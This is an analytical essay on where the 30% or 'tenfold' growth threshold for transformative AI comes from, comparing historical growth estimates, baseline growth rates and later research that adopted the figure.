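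Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes a long series of English income per head, and its growth rate rises over time, as in the French series. But no obvious year divides the old economy from the new in Britain, where industrialisation began. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, starts his explanation with the early modern expansion of trade, which caused a boom in English textiles and pushed wages unusually high. High wages gave employers a reason to buy labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. Coal did not matter much to growth until the nineteenth century, when the trade boom was already centuries old. If Allen is right, a comparison that starts in 1700 takes its "before" rate from the middle of the process and makes the acceleration look smaller than it was.

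Ordinary measures of output also don't capture the whole gain from new kinds of goods. A household in 2000 could buy a telephone or a course of penicillin, which nobody could buy in 1800 at any price. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of output per head since then by an extra factor of four, an adjustment he called somewhat arbitrary, and also published a version without it. Muehlhauser's thirtyfold rise in average income since 1800 includes this adjustment. In Roodman's series, which omits it, income per head rose about eight and a half times between 1820 and 2000.

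A quadrupling spread evenly over two centuries adds 0.7 percentage points a year. Growth between 1820 and 1870 would then be about 1.5% instead of 0.84%, or 16 times the 1–1700 average instead of 9 times. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also improved and became more varied between 800 and 1800, in ways he could not quantify. Correcting only the later period exaggerates the acceleration. The uncorrected figures probably understate growth in both periods, and nobody knows how this affects the ratio between them.

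### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, avoided choosing dates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He supposed that the economy has passed through a few growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, and looked for the doubling times that best fit the whole history of world output at once. He used DeLong's data, extended back to two million BCE.

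His simpler model treats world output as the sum of several exponential curves, each representing an economy that has grown at its own steady rate from the start. A fast-growing economy that starts small enough can add little to the total for thousands of years, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones and determines how fast world output grows. He needed four curves to get a good fit.

The third curve in this model had no natural interpretation, and it seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a second model with three modes, in which two economies *x* and *y* combine into

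*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where the power *a* determines how abruptly one replaces the other. At *a* = 1 this is the ordinary sum. At high values the world switches almost instantly to whichever economy is larger, as it would if the two competed for the same land and labour. Values near zero make for a very slow transition, in which the old and new economies help each other. The best fit had a power of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

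| Growth mode | Doubling time, four modes | Began to dominate | Doubling time, three modes | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the three-mode model, which Hanson preferred, output doubles 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. In the other model it doubles 57 times as fast, and the acceleration comes in two steps. Growth sped up by a factor of 15 when an unnamed mode took over around 1730, and by a further factor of 4 with industry in the twentieth century. The factor of 15 is not far from Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

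Hanson's factors exceed ten because he compares the growth modes themselves, while Cotra compares average growth in two periods. During a transition, the world's growth rate is a blend of the old and the new. Suppose an old economy of size 99 grows by 0.1% a year and a new one of size 1 grows by 5%. Together they grow by 0.15% at first. A century later, the new economy has reached 131 and the old one 109, and the combined growth rate is 2.8%. The combined rate has risen by a factor of about 19, but the new economy grew fifty times as fast as the old one throughout. Hanson tries to estimate that factor of fifty. He found a possible trace of an early, fast-growing sector in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and at that time world output took around a century to double.

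The three-mode result calls for caution, though, because it depends on an industrial growth rate that the world economy has never reached. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year. Hanson explained that the world was still in a long transition, which would reach its halfway point in 2020. His formula puts overall growth at that point at the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.7% a year. In Roodman's series, growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7% a year, and DeLong's allowance for new goods would not close the gap.

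Hanson had tested both models on data that stopped in 1900. The three-mode version gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the transition at 2060 and predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century. The four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's figures. Hanson inferred that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates, so the slow growth since 2000 might only mean that the transition will come later than predicted. It might also mean that the 6.3-year doubling time was wrong. A fit to past data can hardly settle this, because the four-mode model's average error is already smaller than the average uncertainty in the estimates it fits, as Hanson (2000) notes in a later revision.

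A factor of 144 would put the threshold for a transition comparable to the industrial revolution far above 30%, and the exact figure would depend on whether one applies the factor to the growth rate or to the doubling time. Multiplying 3% growth by 144 gives 432% a year, at which the economy doubles in about five months. Dividing the present doubling time of 23 years by 144 gives two months, or growth of about 7,000% a year. At a factor of ten, the two calculations nearly agree, giving 30% and 34%. Hanson started from the 6.3-year industrial doubling time instead of present growth. He used the ratios between each pair of earlier modes, including one for the growth of animal brains before humans, and found that the next mode would double the economy every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

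The older ratios are even less reliable. For hunting, Hanson used an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE, which Roodman believes contains an arithmetic error. The original calculation multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which comes to 9.65 million. Changing the estimate would have little effect on the ratio between farming and industry, but it would affect the impression that growth has repeatedly made the same very large jump.

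### Garfinkel's doubts about the early data

Ben Garfinkel questioned whether anyone can say how fast the economy grew before 1500. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he examined Kremer's 1993 claim that growth has tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy since farming began. The claim had become popular among people interested in the long-term future, who saw it as a reason to expect further acceleration.

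Garfinkel found very little support for the view that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all went back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted Kremer's kind of equation to the population data up to 1700, the parameter for acceleration lay somewhere between –0.2 and 0.5, where zero means steady exponential growth, so the data were consistent with no acceleration at all. He also looked at archaeological datasets, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which researchers use as a rough guide to a region's population. Some of these showed surges at different times in different places, often around the start of intensive farming. But he gave a one in three chance that the datasets were useless for deciding how growth had changed.

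He did not doubt that the growth rate rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. His criticism applies to the size of the rise, because every estimate of how many times faster growth became depends on the early average. Even figures for the more recent past are less reliable than they look. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population differed by up to 15%.

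Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented at length on the post, agreed that the figures from the year 1 to 1500 were mostly unreliable. He noted that a 50% error in the population of the year 1 would be enough to affect the evidence that growth sped up between ancient and medieval times. But he thought even bad data could rule out some possibilities. If output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have risen about 13,000-fold before the year 1. In Roodman's series, it rose 49-fold. No plausible error in the population of 10,000 BCE could explain the difference, so growth must have accelerated at some point between the start of farming and 1700, unless the figure for the year 1 is badly wrong. Christiano acknowledged that it could be. If output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, steady growth would imply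 a rise of about 100-fold over the previous ten thousand years, which is much more plausible.

### One step or a gradual rise

Nobody in this debate disputes that growth has been much faster since about 1800 than before. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky observes that this could reflect either continuous acceleration or a fundamentally new growth mode. If growth rose in a step, we can compare the rates before and after it, but if growth has risen gradually throughout history, the industrial revolution is just one part of a longer acceleration.

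Garfinkel leaned towards a transition lasting a few hundred years, but without much confidence. He thought the economies before and after it differed in kind. In farming societies, muscle and firewood supplied most of the energy, goods moved at the speed of animals or the wind, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. He also pointed to present-day countries of similar size that grow at very different rates, and to countries whose growth surged once they removed an obstacle such as bad government. Pre-modern societies may have had many such obstacles at once.

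Christiano replied that a long list of differences favors gradual change. If seven things affect growth and improve at different times, the growth rate will rise smoothly, so anyone who believes in a step has to explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel answered in the comments on his post that economic historians commonly believe they did change within the same few centuries, and often link them in a chain of causes, as Allen does. Garfinkel found none of these accounts fully satisfying, however. Christiano also argued that gradual acceleration needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate modes, and that the modes fit the data after 1500, the best available, very badly. Hanson ran into this problem with his own first model and had to add a fourth curve to make the change from farming to industry slow enough. Garfinkel saw no reason why a messy transition spreading from country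 to country should look like two neat exponential curves.

Roodman's results favour some kind of break. He fitted a model of gradual but random acceleration to the data up to 1700 and found that world output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the histories he simulated. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, fitting the model to all the data up to the preceding date, and actual output was above the 90th percentile both times. He took this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and later wrote in reply to Garfinkel that accelerations might be best seen as episodic.

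The other comes from a rule that the research group AI Impacts drew from long-run data in *Historical economic growth trends*. The group estimates that each doubling of the world economy multiplies the percentage growth rate by between 1.4 and 1.7. World output rose about sevenfold from 1700 to 1913, so by this rule growth should have become 2.6 to 4.3 times as fast. Growth in 1870–1913 was actually 11 times as fast as in 1500–1700. It therefore accelerated more than the size of the economy alone would explain, although errors in the figures for 1500 could account for part of the excess.

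If growth sped up gradually, no single acceleration factor is specific to the industrial revolution. Under the AI Impacts rule, growth becomes ten times as fast whenever the economy has expanded somewhere between 22-fold and 100-fold, so the acceleration over any period depends on how much the economy grew during it. "Ten times faster" would then be a convenient unit for large accelerations, and the industrial revolution would be one example of an acceleration that size.

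If growth rose in a step, its acceleration can be measured by dividing the settled rate of the industrial economy by that of the farming economy. But the farming rate is the least certain number in the record, and the industrial rate had not settled by 1850. A forecaster who takes the step seriously should probably compare 0.1% with the 3% of recent decades, a factor of thirty, or use Hanson's figures of 57 or 144. Garfinkel thought that if growth did not accelerate steadily, the earlier eras most likely had no characteristic rate, only irregular growth beneath a rough ceiling. In that case, an average from the year 1 to 1700 would not describe any actual century very well.

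Depending on the comparison, total world output grew about 5 to 22 times as fast from 1820 to 1913 as in an earlier period ending in 1700. Ten is near the middle of that range in proportional terms. With present growth of 3%, the range corresponds to thresholds from 15% to 66%, and the HYDE margins for population would widen it further. Unless the population figures are badly wrong, a factor of thirty or more requires a later end date, an earlier period that stops at the year 1000, the use of output per head, or Hanson's assumption that a faster growth mode underlay the observed averages. A factor below 5 requires a starting point after 1700, when growth had already begun to rise, or a large error in the population of 1500.

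## Which present growth rate to multiply

Cotra multiplied 2–3%, which she gave as the present growth rate of the world economy. In Davidson's work, 3% is the growth rate of world output, while 2% is the growth rate of GDP per capita at the frontier.

### Where Davidson uses each rate

In the blog post presenting his findings, Davidson multiplies the 3% by ten to get 30%, and explains that the economy would then double every 2–3 years instead of every 20–30. These doubling times are approximate. An economy that doubles in 20 years grows by 3.5% a year and one that doubles in 30 years grows by 2.3%, so ten times the present rate could be anything from 23% to 35%.

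His examples of tenfold growth draw on both measures. Electrification in the United Kingdom and the United States lasted from 1880 to 1950, and he calculates that it would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to about 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four years. Electrification happened at the frontier, where income per person was growing by about 2% a year, so ten times that rate would be about 20%. The spread of phones to billions of people, many of them in poorer countries, fits better with growth of world output.

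Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy opens its summary with the 2% rate. He uses it in the case against explosive growth, his term for growth of world output above 30% a year. He calls this case the standard story. On a logarithmic scale, US GDP per capita since 1870 is close to a straight line, and extending the line gives growth of about 2% a year until 2100. World output would grow slightly faster because of population growth and catch-up growth. The case for explosive growth relies on world output since 10,000 BCE, so the two sides also disagree about which series to extend.

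Elsewhere in the report, Davidson puts growth of world output over the previous 20 years at about 3.5%, which would make a tenfold acceleration 35%. He also mentions in passing how hard it would be for GDP *per capita* to grow by 3%, "let alone 30%". These differences don't affect his main question, which is whether growth on this scale is plausible. The economists in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. Even with a percentage point added for population growth, their forecasts are far below both 20% and 30%. The choice of baseline matters for deciding whether growth of, say, 22% would count as transformative.

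Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of a longer review, describes 30% growth as a tenfold increase over the rate in modern frontier economies. That implies a current rate of 3% a year, but income per person in these economies has grown by about 2% a year, and even total US output grew by an average of about 2.5% a year from 2018 to 2025.

### Present growth in the official figures

The International Monetary Fund's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) estimates that world output grew in 2025 by 3.4% on the main measure and by 2.9% on another. Ten times these rates would be 34% and 29%.

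The two figures differ because world growth is a weighted average of growth in each country, and the weights depend on how economists convert each country's output into dollars. They can use market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. Suppose a haircut costs $30 in a rich country and the equivalent of $6 in a poor one. At market exchange rates, five haircuts in the poor country count as much as one in the rich country, while at purchasing power parity each haircut counts the same.

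Many things are cheaper in poorer countries, so purchasing power parity gives those countries more weight than market exchange rates do. It also raises the measured size of the world economy in 2025 from $118 trillion to $210 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes world growth rates for both sets of weights, so the weights can be roughly estimated. At purchasing power parity, advanced economies grew by 1.9% in 2025 and emerging and developing economies by 4.4%. World growth was 3.4%, three fifths of the way from the lower rate to the higher, so emerging and developing economies must have about 60% of the weight. The same calculation gives them about 42% at market exchange rates. Because they grow faster, world growth is higher when measured at purchasing power parity.

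Purchasing power parity is the better match for the historical comparison because Maddison's long-run estimates are in international dollars, which adjust for purchasing power. Multiplying a baseline growth rate calculated at market exchange rates by the factor of ten from those estimates would mix two measures.

A single year's growth is a poor baseline on either measure. World output shrank by 2.7% in 2020 and grew by 6.7% in 2021, so multiplying those rates by ten would give thresholds of –27% and 67%. From 2018 to 2025, growth averaged about 3.0% a year at purchasing power parity and 2.6% at market exchange rates, which gives thresholds of 30% and 26%. In its October 2026 update, the IMF put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as Khaleej Times reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). These figures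 are close enough to 3% that Davidson's baseline still looks reasonable five years later.

Cotra described her range of 2–3% as a growth rate for the whole world economy, but 2% is harder to support on that measure. Even at market exchange rates, world growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2008 to 2017, a period that included the global financial crisis. The most natural source for a 2% baseline is growth in income per person in frontier economies.

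### The parts of world growth

We can also use the April figures to divide world growth into the parts that Davidson describes. The IMF gives growth of total output and of output per head for both groups of countries, and the difference between the two rates is roughly population growth. In 2025, population grew by roughly 0.3% in the advanced economies and 1.0% in the emerging and developing ones, while output per head grew by 1.6% and 3.4%.

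If output per head had grown by 1.6% everywhere, it would have added 1.6 percentage points to world growth. It grew 1.8 points faster in the emerging economies, which have 60% of the weight at purchasing power parity, so catch-up growth added about 1.1 points. Population growth, weighted in the same way, added about 0.7 points.

| Part of world growth in 2025 | At purchasing power parity | At market exchange rates |
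|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per head at the advanced economies' rate | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Catch-up growth | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Population growth | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Total | 3.4% | 2.9% |

Rounding in the published figures could shift each part by about a tenth of a point. The advanced economies are also a broader group than the frontier, since they include countries well behind the United States. But the table shows that slightly less than half of world growth at purchasing power parity came from the kind of growth Davidson's 2% measures.

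Most of the catch-up growth came from Asia. According to the IMF, output per person in 2025 grew by 5.0% in emerging Asia, 1.9% in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.6% in Latin America. Latin America grew no faster per person than the advanced economies, so it did not catch up. China's total output grew by an average of 8.3% a year from 2008 to 2017 and by 5.0% in 2025, and the IMF expects it to grow by only 3.3% in 2031. Much of the gap between the two baselines therefore depends on growth in a few Asian countries.

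Events can also change this gap quickly. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, reported in *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) that the IMF's October forecasts for 2026 were 2.1% for advanced economies and 3.7% for emerging and developing ones. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is down from 2.5 in the April figures for 2025. The IMF attributed the uneven growth to the energy shock from war in the Middle East and to demand for AI equipment, neither of which has much to do with how fast poor countries adopt established technology.

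### Converting one threshold into the other

Thresholds for output per head and for total output are easy to confuse, because both are percentages of a similar size. If output per head grows at a rate *g* and population at a rate *n*, total output grows at a rate *G*, where

1 + *G* = (1 + *g*)(1 + *n*)

Suppose that growth in output per head at the frontier rises tenfold, from 2% a year to 20%, that the rest of the world grows at the same rate, and that population grows by 1%. Total output then grows by a factor of 1.20 × 1.01 = 1.212, or about 21% a year. Conversely, if total output grows by 30% and population by 1%, output per head grows by a factor of 1.30 / 1.01 = 1.287, or about 29% a year, which is about fourteen times the frontier rate of 2%.

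Population growth of 1% therefore accounts for only about one point of the ten between 20% and 30%. The rest comes from multiplying the whole 3% baseline by ten, including the population and catch-up growth it already contains. If each part grew ten times as fast, the population would grow by about 10% a year and double in just over seven years. Since this will not happen, almost all the extra growth would have to come from output per head.

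The table below converts several possible baselines into a threshold for total world output. For baselines that measure output per head, it assumes population grows by 1% a year and the whole world shares the faster growth.

| Baseline | Present rate | Ten times that rate | Threshold for total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, 20 years before Davidson's report | 3.5% | 35% | 35% |
| World output since 1900 | 3% | 30% | 30% |
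| World output, 2018–2025, market exchange rates | 2.6% | 26% | 26% |
| Frontier output per head, about 150 years | 2% | 20% | 21% |
| US output per head since 1870 | 1.8% | 18% | 19% |
| Advanced economies' output per head, 2018–2025 | 1.4% | 14% | 15% |

All of these are defensible figures for current economic growth, but the highest threshold is more than twice the lowest. An economy growing 35% a year doubles in 2.3 years, while one growing 15% a year takes about five.

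### The case for frontier growth

Growth in frontier countries has been stable. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson notes that US income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870 and that other frontier countries show similar trends. Multiplying this rate by ten would have given a forecaster a threshold of about 20% in 1913, in 1970 or today. Growth in world output has been much less stable. In Roodman's series, it averaged 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1913 and 3.9% from 1950 to 2019, so the tenfold threshold would have been 21% for a forecaster in 1913 and 39% for one using the later average. Davidson attributes the rise in world growth between 1900 and 1960 to catch-up growth. A definition based on world output would therefore have become harder to meet because poorer countries were adopting existing technology.

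Catch-up growth could raise the baseline much further. Davidson mentions that China never sustained growth of more than 10% a year. If all emerging and developing economies grew by 10% a year while advanced ones stayed at 1.9%, world output at purchasing power parity would grow by about 6.8% a year. Ten times that is 68%, so the threshold would more than double without any new invention at the frontier.

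Population growth has a similar effect. Suppose two worlds have the same rate of technological progress and 2% annual growth in output per person, but population is constant in one and grows by 1% a year in the other. To meet the tenfold threshold, AI would have to raise total growth to 20% in the first world and about 30% in the second. Using growth in output per person as the baseline avoids this difference.

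Data for the frontier are also better. Statisticians can calculate US growth from prices and output in one currency, so they don't have to choose between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity. They still have to correct for inflation and new goods, but a world estimate requires those corrections for every country.

Davidson points out that some of the changes behind long-run US growth can happen only once, such as women's entry into paid work, rising education and the movement of people of colour into better-paid occupations. He cites an estimate that better use of people's talents may explain a significant part of US growth over 60 years. Without such changes, the frontier rate might have been well below 2%. Recent growth has also been weaker, with output per head in the advanced economies rising by only 0.8% a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the IMF. A forecaster who used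 that decade as the baseline would call growth of 8% a tenfold acceleration.

### The case for world output

World output fits the idea behind the definition, because Karnofsky compared transformative AI with events that changed civilisation as a whole. A measure of the richest countries leaves out most of the world's people. If AI brought rapid growth to the United States and nowhere else, frontier growth could rise tenfold while world growth rose much less. That might still be a historic event, but it would not be a worldwide transition.

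Cotra's factor of ten also comes from world output. Population growth accounted for most of the growth in world output before 1700 and about half of it between 1820 and 1870. If she had removed population growth from the baseline, she would have had to remove it from the historical comparison as well. In Roodman's series, output per person grew about 21 times as fast in 1820–1870 as in 1–1700 for the world, and about 34 times as fast for France. Multiplying 2% by these factors gives 42% and 68%.

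Both numbers are unreliable because early growth in output per head was close to zero, but they show the direction of the error. A threshold of 20%, though it looks cautious, multiplies a baseline from output per head by a factor from total output. Using output per head for both would give a threshold above 30%.

A defender of the frontier baseline could reply that a ratio between population growth in 1600 and economic growth today means little, because they are different kinds of growth. More people living at the same low standard is hardly what anyone now means by progress. On this view, the factor of ten is only a rough way of saying "very large", and it is reasonable to apply it to whichever rate best describes present progress. This position is coherent, but anyone who takes it can no longer claim that the factor of ten comes from history.

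Davidson's theory of growth is a reason to keep population in the comparison. He argues that before about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop made growth accelerate until people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI systems that could replace human workers might restart the loop, because people could invest output in building more AI systems. In his simplest example, the total supply of labour is human labour plus AI labour.

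In this theory, AI systems play the role that additional people played before 1880, but economists would not count them as people. If a farming society of 100 workers doubles to 200 and its output doubles too, output per head does not change. If a society of 100 workers instead builds 100 AI systems that each produce as much as a person, total output also doubles, but so does output per head. Total output is therefore the more consistent measure of past and future growth for anyone who expects AI to accelerate growth by adding workers.

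This argument depends on the theory, but many economists instead attribute the industrial revolution to a one-off change in how people produced goods. The simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the theory, is that a factor and the rate it multiplies should come from the same measure. On balance, 3% is the better baseline for a factor of ten that comes from world output. The frontier rate is better for someone who wants a stable standard and is willing to choose the factor on other grounds.

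### If the baseline falls

"Ten times the present rate" and "30% a year" are equivalent only while the world economy grows by 3% a year. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives reasons to expect growth to slow later this century if AI does not raise it. United Nations projections show population growth slowing significantly, which directly reduces growth of total output. It may also reduce growth of output per head. In semi-endogenous growth models, new ideas become harder to find, so a steady rate of progress requires ever more researchers. When population growth slows, the number of researchers eventually grows more slowly too.

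In the simplest models of this kind, long-run growth of output per head is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. Suppose the number of researchers grows as fast as the population, the population grows by 1% a year, and output per head grows by 2%. If population growth then halved, growth of output per head would eventually halve too, to 1%. Total growth would fall from about 3% to 1.5%, and a threshold of ten times that rate would fall from 30% to 15%. The actual decline could be smaller if countries put a larger share of their people into research, as frontier countries have done in the past.

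Davidson thinks there is at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing 1.4% a year. He also considers a rise to 4% compatible with the standard story. The table shows how different rates would affect the two thresholds.

| World growth without transformative AI | Ten times that rate | 30% as a multiple of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 7.5 |
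| 3% | 30% | 10 |
| 1.4% | 14% | 21 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 150 |

If the baseline is 1.4%, software that raised growth to 20% a year would easily meet the relative threshold but fall well short of the fixed one. The last row is an extreme case, but it shows the weakness of a threshold that moves with the baseline. If growth fell almost to zero, AI could count as transformative by restoring the growth that rich countries had throughout the twentieth century, and if growth stopped altogether, the threshold would be zero.

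A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because as growth slows it comes to require an acceleration much greater than tenfold, which is harder to justify by analogy with the industrial revolution. People who had lived all their lives with 1.4% growth would probably experience 14% as a transformation, since the economy would double in about five years instead of fifty.

The difference is small for forecasts of the next few years. The IMF expects world growth of 3.1% in 2031 at purchasing power parity, slightly below the 3.3% average from 2008 to 2017. At market exchange rates it expects 2.4%, the same as in that decade. The two thresholds would diverge mainly over the longer periods that Cotra and Davidson considered, up to 2100.

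AI can also change the baseline. Khaleej Times reported in October 2026 that, in the IMF's assessment, strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock and helping keep world growth above 3%. A forecaster who used 2026 as the baseline would therefore include some of the effect that the threshold is meant to measure. If AI gradually raised growth to 6% and the forecaster recalculated each year, the threshold would rise to 60%, and AI could transform the economy over several decades without growth ever reaching it. Fixing the baseline at a date before AI had much effect on growth avoids this but turns "ten times the present rate" into a fixed percentage.

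## How later research adopted or changed the 30% figure

After 2021, economists and other AI researchers adopted the 30% figure from Davidson's definition of explosive growth. They generally cited his report rather than deriving the figure again from the industrial revolution. Some kept the number but reworded the definition, while others chose a different number or dropped growth rates altogether.

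### Growth above the previous peak

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against the view that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They thought the odds were about even that widespread automation would bring explosive growth by 2100. They define growth as explosive in any year when gross world product (GWP) exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. While the economy is growing steadily, that highest level is the previous year's, so the definition means annual growth above 30%.

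The wording matters after a crash. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 70 and GWP recovered to 95 a year later, it would have grown by 36% that year but still be below its old peak. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule, it would have to pass 130 to count. In the milder case of the pandemic, world output grew by 6.7% in 2021 but was only 3.8% above its 2019 level, because it had fallen in 2020.

The rule does not require fast growth to last. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth relies on this, since it concerns a possibly temporary surge in output while firms automate many tasks in a short time. If automation tripled output at a steady rate over four years and growth then returned to 3%, output would grow by about 32% in each of those four years, and all four would count as explosive. Cotra's historical comparison, in contrast, used growth rates averaged over long periods.

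Erdil and Besiroglu describe explosive growth as an order of magnitude faster than is typical in frontier economies, which would put the threshold at 20–25%. Their 30% threshold instead matches ten times the growth of world output, so growth of 27% would fit their description without reaching the threshold. They kept Davidson's figure, which they defend as consistent with his definition, but changed his wording.

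In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had already used a rule based on the previous peak, with a lower threshold. It ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks made predictions about threats to humanity. The tournament defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world GDP in a year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. That is growth of 15%, or five times the present world rate. The definition doesn't require AI to be the cause, so 16% growth from cheap fusion power would also count.

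Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median superforecaster gave transformative AI in this sense a 3.75% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 16%. Asked separately about growth above 15% by 2100, they gave 3% and 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so small differences between such probabilities mean little.

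The superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence a 13% chance by 2070, more than three times their figure for 15% growth. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters apparently thought such AI would probably not push measured growth above 15%, half of Davidson's threshold, by 2070.

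Hadshar also put the superforecasters' predictions about computing costs, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model, which then gave about a 35% chance that enough computing power to train transformative AI would be available by 2070. The tournament's lower growth threshold cannot explain why its figure was only 3.75%, since a lower threshold is easier to reach. But the two figures also concern different events, because Cotra's model estimates when the software could be trained, while the tournament's definition requires the growth to appear in the statistics.

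### Two arguments that would survive a change of threshold

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish brought the 30% figure into research on financial markets in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from Karnofsky's 2016 definition and divide it into two cases. In the first, unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human values, causes human extinction. In the second, aligned transformative AI makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year. They take the figure from Davidson and describe such numbers as rough approximations.

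They argue that either case would raise interest rates well before it happened. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate *r* (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *ρ* measures impatience, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *η* is 1, expected growth of 3% gives an interest rate of 4%, growth of 20% gives 21%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

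In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues had argued that because real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The argument would work almost as well with a threshold of 20%, since a rate of 21% would conflict with the market as plainly as one of 31%. Their main evidence, that higher real rates have tended to precede higher growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, does not involve the threshold. In a footnote, they say that one could instead define transformative AI by its ability to perform all cognitive tasks, but that the distinction is not important for their purposes.

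Andrews and Farboodi (2025) followed up on this theory in a paper first circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI*. The paper introduces the possibility as a "dramatic acceleration" in growth, without giving a number. A study of how expectations move bond prices doesn't need an exact threshold, because the theory relates interest rates to any change in expected growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu used 30% in a calculation of their own. They modelled an economy without technological progress that invests part of its output in AI workers. If *c* is the average cost in dollars of the computing hardware and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, long-run growth exceeds 30% when

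*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × 150,000

They estimated *c* at about $15,000 from the price of AI hardware and a best guess at how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, people would need to save about 20% of output, similar to past saving rates in Western countries.

Growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate if wear and tear is small, so with a threshold of 20%, a saving rate of about 13% would be enough. If people saved 20%, growth would reach the threshold even if an AI worker cost almost $27,000 instead of $15,000. A lower threshold makes the conclusion somewhat easier to reach, but Erdil and Besiroglu's case depends much more on the estimate of *c* than on the choice between 20% and 30%, because nobody knows whether software can match the brain's efficiency.

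### Korinek and Suh's 18%

Whether AI counts as transformative in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh depends on the growth threshold used. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) divides all human work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can take over more complex tasks. In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain too complex to automate, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, there is a limit to how complex human work can be, and machines can do all of it within 20 years. Output then grows by 18% a year, which is below the 30% threshold.

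The 18% comes from a formula for long-run growth once machines can do everything:

*g* = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*η*

Here *A* is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year, which Korinek and Suh set at 50 cents. Capital wears out at a rate *δ* of 10% a year, impatience *ρ* is 4%, and *η* is 2, so *g* is (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2, or 0.18. People in this economy invest 56% of output, which is 28 of the 50 cents that each dollar of capital produces. Replacing worn-out capital takes 10 of those 28 cents. The other 18 cents add to the capital stock, so capital grows 18% a year, and output grows at the same rate.

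In the model this growth compounds continuously, so output rises by a factor of *e*^0.18, or 1.197, over a year. Measured annual growth would be 19.7%. The table applies several of the tests for transformative AI or explosive growth to this economy.

| Test | Threshold | Result after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the model's own earlier growth | about 20% a year | 9 times, just short |
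| Lower end of Cotra's range | 20% a year | 19.7%, just short |
| Cotra's doubling within four years | twice the output | 2.05 times, passes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | above 15% a year | passes |
| Davidson, and Chow and colleagues | above 30% a year | fails |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | above 130% of the previous peak | 119.7%, fails |

Korinek and Suh describe the result as growth ten times as fast as under business as usual. With rounding, it meets the tenfold threshold for transformative AI, but it falls well short of 30%. The two thresholds differ here because the model's 2% baseline is a growth rate for frontier economies, while Davidson multiplied the growth rate of world output.

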